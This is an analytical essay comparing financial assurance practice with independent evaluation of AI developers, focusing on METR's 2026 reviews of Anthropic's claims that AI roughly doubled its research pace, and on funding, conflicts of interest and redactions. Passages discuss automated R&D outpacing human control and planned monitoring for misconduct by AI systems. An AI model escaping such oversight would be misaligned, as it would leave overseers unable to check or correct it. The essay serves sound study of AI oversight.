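*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looked for such patterns in nearly 17,000 ordinary audits. A private firm had checked suppliers' factories against codes of conduct on matters such as wages, working hours and safety.

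Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

The result on payment fits what happened in Gujarat, and the result on returning auditors fits the familiarity threat. But neither result comes from an experiment. Factories that volunteer to pay may already be better run, as may companies that choose to buy assurance, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time an auditor returns. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had data on.

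Given the findings on training and team composition, some of the auditors who found less probably didn't know where to look, so finding less doesn't necessarily mean that an auditor was compromised. A developer or regulator that chose an AI evaluator purely for its independence from the industry could end up with people who have no conflicts of interest but little idea of how a lab might make its results look better than they are.

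### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators be independent and have expertise, including an understanding of how tests of AI models can go wrong. It says they should not own equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic and other developers have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the developer still chooses which ones.

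Anthropic's first choice to provide evaluators inside the company was the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty's staff will test models and their safeguards, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Accenture's shares rose 7 percent after the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

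Anthropic itself will pay for the work. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither kind of funding exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

The fee is probably not the biggest problem. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue, far below the 15 percent at which the accountants' code requires extra safeguards for a listed audit client. But the fee could be a much larger share of income at Faculty, where the evaluators work.

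Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more awkward. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and that the two companies were forming a joint business group and would together launch a product for corporate technology chiefs.

Under the accountants' code, a firm can usually buy a client's products on ordinary terms without losing its independence, so Accenture's use of Claude Code might be allowed. But Accenture and Anthropic also market a joint product, and the code generally prohibits such close business relationships with an assurance client unless they are insignificant to both sides and any financial interest is immaterial. An accounting firm with the same ties would probably have to end them or refuse the engagement. Accenture has not called its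 work an assurance engagement, so the code doesn't bar it from doing the work.

One advantage of the arrangement is that Accenture knows how large companies use AI, which Anthropic gives as a reason for choosing it. Another is that Accenture's own programmers rely on Claude, so the firm has reason to care if the model is unsafe. But Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it would lose business if its evaluators frightened customers away. A high speedup figure would also be good advertising for the coding tools that Accenture helps companies adopt.

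### METR's free tokens

METR, by contrast, says it has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI developers. It is funded mainly by grants from foundations and wealthy individuals, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months.

METR does accept free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. For its assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it took no payment and used the free tokens mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. Tokens used this way resemble the desk and the meter readings that the dairy provides to its practitioner. But Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier post that several labs also gave it free access for research that was not part of any evaluation of those labs. That access would look more like a gift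 under the accountants' code, which lets a practitioner accept a gift from an assurance client only if it is trivial.

Barnes acknowledged that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was also willing to take donations from some lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It no longer accepts such donations.

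Gyges (2026) makes the harshest published criticism, concluding in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, and that free tokens are worth millions of dollars.

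Gyges also objects to METR's donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly stopped taking money from Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funds. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

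Gyges thinks METR's remaining weaknesses are its size and its lack of power. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove the supervisors whom regulators station inside it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

The objection about size counts against METR as a supervisor of everything Anthropic does, which is the role Gyges has in mind, but a few capable people could check a single claim about research speed. The objection about tokens has some force, but an organisation that raised $71 million in half a year could presumably resolve it cheaply by buying some of its own.

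The social ties are harder to fix. People who understand how a leading lab does research have often worked at one or have friends who work there. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount a conclusion, but it doesn't make it easier for a reviewer to criticise a friend's work.

Anthropic has given up some of its power over outside reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent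 chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It used a similar right on METR's assessment of research speed, though METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. An evaluator with publishing rights could presumably also make its own expulsion public, which gives Anthropic some reason not to expel it, but this is weaker protection than a legal right to stay.

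Developers can also promise more than they deliver. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, but concluded that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. As long as developers write the terms, evaluators can do little about this except decline the work.

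### Who else could pay?

In a pooled system, every developer pays into a common fund that pays the evaluators. As with the central pool in Gujarat, an evaluator's income then no longer depends directly on satisfying one client. The contributions would have to be compulsory, or at least hard to withdraw. Suppose five developers share the cost in proportion to their computing power and the largest provides 40 percent. If that developer can leave after a critical report, the evaluators still have good reason to keep it happy.

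Philanthropic grants are also a kind of pool, and METR illustrates both their strengths and their weaknesses. A donor can't fire an evaluator from a particular engagement, but in a field this small, the donors' wealth may come from the companies being evaluated. Government funding avoids that problem, but a government that wants its national AI industry to grow, or wants to use the models itself, isn't neutral either.

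Paying evaluators from a pooled fund does little good if developers can still pick the evaluator, because an evaluator who wants to be picked again has a reason to please the developer. A regulator or an independent board could choose instead. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were plenty of auditors to draw from, 42 firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations could assess how fast a leading lab does research, and some would have conflicts of interest involving particular developers. A board that knows about those conflicts would probably do better than a lottery.

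Developers would also have to open their most valuable secrets to people they had not chosen. They might reasonably insist on confidentiality agreements and a right to object to an evaluator that also advises a rival. A limited right to object would be enough. If a developer could reject candidates until it got one it liked, the board would have little control over who was appointed.

### Rotation and second checks

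Mandatory rotation is meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with the companies they audit. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, though member states may allow longer. The United States requires lead partners to rotate every five years but doesn't require companies to change firms. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified unsuccessfully for compulsory rotation of auditors when Congress reformed the profession in 2002.

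The factory study found fewer reported violations when the same auditors returned, which suggests that changing the individuals may bring much of the benefit of rotation. This would suit AI evaluation better than changing organisations, because newcomers need time to learn how a lab keeps its records and which internal results to trust. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on their autumn assessment. An evaluator could replace two of six embedded staff each year and keep four who know the company. But rotation doesn't change who pays. Under Gujarat's old rules, a plant that had to change auditors every three years could look for another lenient one.

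The last remedy is to have someone check the practitioner's work. The same American reform created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Gujarat's back-checks were more direct, because a second team measured the pollution again instead of reading the auditor's file.

Random back-checks deter fabrication best when an auditor does many similar jobs. If back-checkers recheck a fifth of readings, an auditor who invents ten has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them rechecked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completes one large assessment a year would have a 51 percent chance (0.8^3) of going three years without a recheck. With so few assessments, it would be better to recheck part of every one.

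For a speedup claim, a second team could rerun the calculation from the original test scores, draw its own sample of staff interviews, and explain where its assumptions differ. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new evaluators that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access. The second team would need to see the evidence the developer had removed from the public version. Without it, the team could check whether the published account was consistent, but not whether the removed evidence supported it.

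## The 2026 reviews of Anthropic's speedup claims

METR published three documents in 2026 on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In May it reviewed part of the company's February risk report. On 5 November it published a review of the corresponding part of the August report and its own assessment of how fast the company was progressing. METR does not present any of them as an assurance engagement, or as a guarantee that Anthropic's models are safe. But they are probably the closest anyone has come to an outside check on a speedup claim, and we can compare each with what an assurance engagement would have required.

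### The February risk report

Anthropic's risk reports assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One danger they cover is automated research and development (R&D), in which AI does so much of researchers' work that technology, including AI itself, advances too fast for people to control. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low.

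METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of its criticism concerned weaknesses in the staff survey, such as its small sample and coarse questions. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one person's unanswered question as a no.

The counting error is easier to prove than the problem with the sample, but it matters much less. Suppose 16 staff answered, as in the survey for the Opus 4.6 system card, and all of them said the model could not replace a junior researcher. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17 percent of its staff could have disagreed (at 95 percent confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17). If one of the 16 had left the answer blank, the limit would be 18 percent. A practitioner would still have noticed that the error made Anthropic's models look less capable. The follow-up in the system card's survey had the same effect,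 because Anthropic went back only to the people who had answered yes.

METR's other main objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A model that could not replace a junior researcher might still double senior researchers' output. Asking staff whether the model could replace someone would not reveal that speedup, however many were asked.

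METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and in the months since its release nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed.

A practitioner could reach the same mixed verdict, and what to do with it would depend on how the company had worded its claim. Independent evidence could support a clean conclusion if Anthropic had claimed only that the risk was very low, but it could not correct a claim that Anthropic's own survey showed this.

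METR published two versions of this review. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipates the changes expected from Anthropic. METR recommends the first. Readers of an ordinary assurance report rarely get this choice. The practitioner asks the company to correct its errors before publication and then gives a clean conclusion on the corrected version, so the dairy's bank would never learn that the first draft had left out a plant.

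Much of the evidence behind the February report was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which the report only summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic. METR did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

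### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering its models as of 15 July. The company said it was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model and which it did not plan to release.

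Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one of the tests behind these statements. The test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent of the problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 54.8 percent. Anthropic thought a score of 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the comparison probably overstates Model 2's advantage.

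Anthropic most fears that AI research done by AI will become self-reinforcing and produce an "effective scaleup" of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. A doubled pace of progress is far short of that, but the report treats it as a possible early warning, so readers needed to know how close the company was to that doubling.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator came from numbers in that version.

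The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little in practice. A lab would make what used to be a year's worth of progress in 182.5 days at twice the old pace, and in just over 185 days at 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence may still have been literally true. Benzinga read it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. If the 1.97 was instead a comparison with an earlier period, some of the speedup could have come from new staff or better ideas, and AI would then have contributed less.

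METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had privately considered this plausible too, so they disagreed more about what the public should have been told than about the evidence.

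This review resembles an attestation engagement more closely than METR's other work does, because Anthropic had made a specific statement and METR compared it with the company's own records. A practitioner would probably have treated the missing estimate as a material omission, because small differences matter near a threshold. They would have asked Anthropic to publish the central estimate and its uncertainty, and modified the conclusion if it refused.

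A practitioner would also have raised the matter before publication. METR's review appeared 12 weeks after the public report and 113 days after the date the report covered. A lab moving at twice its old pace makes as much progress in 113 days as it used to make in more than seven months, so a correction this late probably describes models the company has already surpassed.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

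METR itself estimated Anthropic's pace for its own assessment, which makes that work more like a direct engagement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. METR staff also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided:

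- measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives scores;
- the computing power used for training in each area;
- test scores for internal models;
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work;
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

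Anthropic could decline individual requests for access. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that it had not asked to. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance on the test scores would probably have wanted to rerun some of the tests. No outside company can confirm the score of a model that only Anthropic's staff have used, the way the dairy's gas supplier can confirm how much gas it delivered.

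METR heard explanations in the interviews that it could not get from the records. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Both could be right about their own part of the company, and fifteen interviews are too few to show which experience was more common.

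### Why 1.9 could be 1.1 or 2.9

The main public evidence is METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa explains that the 95 percent interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. A dairy would leave a similar gap if it published the accuracy of its gas meters without considering whether its list of processing plants was complete.

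Another choice is how to space the tests by difficulty. Suppose a lab's best model could pass the 10 easiest tests at the start of one year, 20 at the end of it, and 40 a year later. If each test is one point harder than the last, the model gained 10 points and then 20, so the pace of progress doubled. But if the 20 hardest tests are only 0.6 points apart, the same test results give a second gain of 12 points, and progress was only 1.2 times as fast.

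METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions of this kind. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so better records would not show which are right.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the estimate from Anthropic's models alone may be the better guide to its progress. METR could not tell which explanation was correct.

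The newer, unreleased models strengthened the case that the acceleration was real because they continued the steeper trend. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. However, Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any return to its normal pace look like an acceleration.

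Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The team drew on both the index and evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

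### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

Even if the 80 percent figure is right, it doesn't mean AI alone doubled the pace. Suppose progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, and AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10. Adding AI's contribution last raises the pace from 12 to 20, a factor of 1.67, while adding it first raises the pace from 10 to 18, a factor of 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the range that would not have surprised METR.

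| Overall pace compared with before | AI's contribution if added last | AI's contribution if added first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.60 |

This affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which requires a doubled pace that is plausibly attributable to AI. METR's central estimates meet both conditions if "attributable" means mostly due to AI, but not if AI has to account for a full doubling on its own. Under that stricter reading, if 80 percent of the increase is due to AI and its contribution is added last, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one.

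METR's baseline also differs from the policy's, because it is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 rather than Anthropic's fastest sustained pace. If the fastest sustained pace was 20 percent above that average, METR's doubling would be a 1.67-fold increase under the policy. However, METR's period includes months when AI was already helping, which on its own would make the increase larger under the policy.

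METR found that AI mostly helped people do research. It could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

### The twelvefold polls

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, an average of about 12 times in October. They voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Slack also shows who chose which reaction, so people may have followed their colleagues.

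Cotra argues that a figure this high is consistent with AI progress going only twice as fast. Like Redwood Research, she assumes that faster staff speed up only part of AI progress and still need computing power for experiments. She estimates that training methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. In her model, labour and computing power matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

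She adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She puts the required speedup after several months at perhaps 10 times, compared with Redwood's 5.3. Redwood's constants would turn a twelvefold labour speedup into progress nearly three times as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or new ideas have become harder to find, or both.

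Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. Her reasoning would also have fit a poll result of 5 instead of 12, so the match is weak support for either the doubling or the polls. It does show that we can't dismiss either one because the polls were higher.

### The assessment as an engagement

Part of METR's assessment could have had criteria in the accountants' sense, because the index, the models and the dates are definite enough for another team with the same data to recalculate the 1.9. To reach its overall judgement of "about twice", METR combined the index with interviews and internal measurements, but no published rule specifies how much weight each should get. METR's own team did not fully agree after looking at the same material, which would be a serious problem under the test of reliability.

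METR had much better evidence than anyone else outside Anthropic, but an assurance practitioner would have had to establish that the evidence was complete as well as relevant. For the index, a practitioner might have compared Anthropic's list of internal models with records of its training runs to check that no disappointing model was missing. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. If it declined an important one, a practitioner would have had to find other evidence or report a scope limitation.

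Midway through, Anthropic did drop one planned check, which covered how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Under ISSA 5000, a client needs a good reason to change the terms of an engagement, and wanting to avoid an awkward result doesn't count. The missing check probably matters little for measuring how fast the index rose. It could matter more for explaining the rise, since moving chips from safety work to capabilities research might speed up progress without any help from AI.

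METR took no payment and had sole control of the methods and conclusions. Its terms were worse in its October review of another part of the August report, when Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a veto and had access only to the report's internal version. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for the finding.

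One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, and METR disclosed this. The accountants' code treats such talks as a self-interest threat and suggests either taking the person off the team or having someone else review their judgements. METR chose the weaker remedy, but it may have had few replacements who understood the work.

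METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. This is close to what the code calls an intimidation threat, even if nobody at Anthropic threatened METR. If METR lost access to one company, it would have only a handful of other leading AI developers to turn to, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies.

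METR's conclusion fits neither level of assurance. METR gave an estimate, a range and the reasons it might be wrong, and disclosed that the team had disagreed. A practitioner's report gives a single conclusion on behalf of the firm, and readers don't learn whether anyone on the team objected. METR's form is more informative for a quantity as uncertain as research speed, but it is harder to summarise. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a fair summary, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and simplifies METR's comparison with a period of about 19 months to "a year ago".

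### Evidence that only METR saw

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

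This was not a scope limitation, because METR had the evidence and used it to reach its conclusions. Its readers lacked the evidence, and their doubt is about whether METR interpreted it well. The dropped compute check and any requests that Anthropic declined are closer to scope limitations, because METR never saw the results.

Readers of an assurance report don't see the evidence either, but the criteria are public, the practitioner follows a known standard, and in some countries a regulator inspects the files. METR's readers had less to rely on. They had a defined method for the index but not for the share due to AI, and Cotra notes that they didn't have METR's reasons for the share either.

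Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered the ones they worry about, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too, so another competent team might have read it differently.

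The terms gave readers some protection by allowing METR to tell them whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. A table in the assessment lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. A company that hires a practitioner normally has no right to delete parts of the assurance report, but a practitioner has a duty of confidentiality and would seldom put trade secrets in the report.

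Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing the methods that caused it could increase the danger. Brinsa, citing the AP, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

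Safety and commercial advantage would justify different redactions. Publishing a training method could help rivals and would be risky on either ground. An estimate of how much of the speedup was due to AI would reveal much less about how to achieve it, though competitors might still learn from it how far ahead Anthropic was. Without seeing the redacted material, outsiders can't judge how much Anthropic removed for each reason.

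METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". No independent body had the job of deciding whether each redaction was justified. METR had seen the redacted evidence and could have done that job, but only if Anthropic had agreed to accept its decisions. The EU's plan to make omitted trade secrets subject to assurance is a possible model for such a check.

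Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggested that legislators ask for the full assessment. They could presumably read it in confidence, which would address Anthropic's concern about rivals, but they would need expert staff to judge whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions.

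## How far the precedent carries

The argument from precedent starts with something like the dairy. A practitioner can make its emissions figure more trustworthy without publishing its gas bills. A speedup claim is also a figure that a company works out from private records, so a practitioner should be able to do the same for it. The argument succeeds only if research speed meets the conditions that make assurance useful for emissions:

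- People agree on criteria for the figure.
- The practitioner can inspect the records behind it.
- Competent practitioners exist.
- Users can rely on a short conclusion without seeing the evidence.
- The practitioner knows in which direction the company is likely to be wrong.
- A false claim costs the company something.

### Criteria, records and people

No recognised body has published criteria for a speedup figure. A developer could write suitable criteria now for merged code, the dates when staff got each model, and the slope of a capability index. It could not yet do so for AI's share of the acceleration, the figure most readers want, because that share depends on a baseline nobody can observe.

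A leading AI developer logs its code, computing and staff more completely than the dairy's farmers log their herds. An assurer could also check some of the developer's claims against outside evidence. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, whose invoices would show how fast the supply had grown, and anyone can test a model once it is public.

Outside evidence can conflict with the company's own. IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Both could be right, since Epoch AI can't test models that Anthropic hasn't released. A practitioner would still have to explain the difference before giving a clean conclusion, as the dairy's practitioner would if the invoices didn't match the boiler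 logs.

Competent assessors are harder to find than records. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations can test these models rigorously, and that the lack of technical standards makes test results hard to compare. The supply has grown a little since. Anthropic now works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and is in early talks with several others. None of them is known for assurance work, and accounting firms don't know how a lab trains a model. A joint team could provide both kinds of expertise, just as an assurance practitioner brings in a combustion engineer.

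### Relying on a conclusion without the evidence

The dairy's bank can accept a one-sentence conclusion because it knows the criteria and the standard. Readers of METR's work on Anthropic had much less to rely on, and METR had to withhold most of its best evidence.

To deal with the secrecy, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. It also proposes an accreditation scheme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms. These checks would give the public a reason to trust a short conclusion. The United States created that body only in 2002, after Enron collapsed, so a field as young as AI auditing probably won't get one quickly.

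Readers can also take a short conclusion to cover more than its authors intended. METR (2026), a summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, first appeared inside Anthropic's system card. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it in between. METR had ten business days of access and looked at whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, but someone who skimmed the system card could easily have assumed that it had.

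### Which way a company is likely to be wrong

The dairy wants its emissions to look low, so its practitioner can spend most of the time looking for plants the dairy left out and very little looking for invented ones, which would only raise the total. Readers can treat an unchecked figure of 34,200 tonnes as a probable minimum. When the dairy advertises a reduction, it wants its emissions in the starting year to look high instead, but anyone can work that out from the claim.

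Whether a developer has reason to report a high or low speedup depends on whom it is addressing. The clearest reason to report a high one is to persuade investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as putting "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, at the core of its business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. A high speedup is evidence that the plan is working.

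Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, gives the company some reason to conclude that it is still below the threshold of doubled progress, because the measures it plans to take at that point would divert money and skilled people from other work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes these measures. Anthropic would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for misconduct by staff or AI systems. It would also systematically assess its models' alignment, and it aims to find more ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

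Companies also have other reasons to report a high or low figure for how much AI speeds up their research. In September Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Brinsa reports that his first concern was how much of the work on new models AI was already doing. A high figure supports his argument. Lawyers who draft a prospectus also tend to warn about every risk, including the risk that research is moving too fast to control. But a company that wants to hide a lead from competitors has a reason to report a low figure.

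Anthropic's statements in November show how hard it is to guess the bias. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its prospectus, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that the statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's direction. Nothing here indicates bad faith, but the second statement shows that readers can't assume Anthropic will always deny crossing its own threshold.

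Family businesses have a similar problem, because they want to show a low profit to the tax office and a high one to the bank. It helps that both can ask to see the same accounts. A developer could likewise commit to one defined speedup figure and use it in its prospectus, risk reports and press releases. Exaggerating the figure to please investors would then bring the developer closer to its own safety threshold, so its incentives to overstate and understate the speedup would work against each other. This works only if crossing the threshold has real consequences, since a company that can ignore its safety policy loses nothing by reporting a high number.

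### Testing for overstatement and for omission

Practitioners look for overstatements by starting from the reported figure and tracing each part of it back to evidence. They look for omissions in the opposite direction, working forward from a separate list, such as the dairy's property register.

One common sampling method shows why the direction matters. The practitioner picks tonnes at random from the reported total and examines the plants they came from, so plants that report more emissions are more likely to be selected. Suppose one of the dairy's plants reports 100 tonnes when it should report 2,000. If the practitioner draws 20 tonnes from the reported total of 34,200, the chance of selecting that plant is about 6 percent. Had the plant reported correctly, the chance would have been about 68 percent. Larger understatements are therefore harder to detect, and a plant that reports nothing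 cannot be selected.

A speedup is a ratio, so an error in either number can distort it. A practitioner who doesn't know whether the speedup is more likely to be overstated or understated has to check both numbers for errors in both directions.

| Possible error | In the recent pace | In the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup too high | Entries that don't belong, such as test scores nobody can reproduce | Missing entries, such as a strong early model |
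| Speedup too low | Missing entries, such as a powerful unreleased model | Entries that don't belong, such as test scores inflated by leaked questions |

Suppose a developer's capability index rose by 10 points in one year and by 19 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. The practitioner checks the logs of the developer's computing clusters and finds a model that is not on the list. It finished training just before the end of the second year and scored 3 points higher than any listed model. Including it raises the second year's gain to 22 points and the ratio to 2.2.

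An omission can also make the speedup look too high. If the missing model dates from the end of the first year and beat its contemporaries by one point, including it raises the first year's gain to 11 and lowers the second year's to 18, because the second year now starts from a higher level. The ratio drops by about 14 percent, from 1.9 to 1.64. A practitioner who worked only from the company's list would have confirmed 1.9 in both cases.

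### An estimate of 1.97 and a limit of 2

When auditors set a materiality threshold, they often start with a rule of thumb, such as 5 percent of some benchmark. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned against relying on this rule alone, because a smaller error can matter a great deal if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan's terms.

In August, for example, Anthropic claimed that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. One of the indicators behind the claim implied 1.97. A practitioner who applied the 5 percent rule of thumb would accept that figure even if the correct one were 2.07, which would make the claim false. Because 1.97 is only about 1.5 percent away from 2, the practitioner would need a materiality threshold below 1.5 percent.

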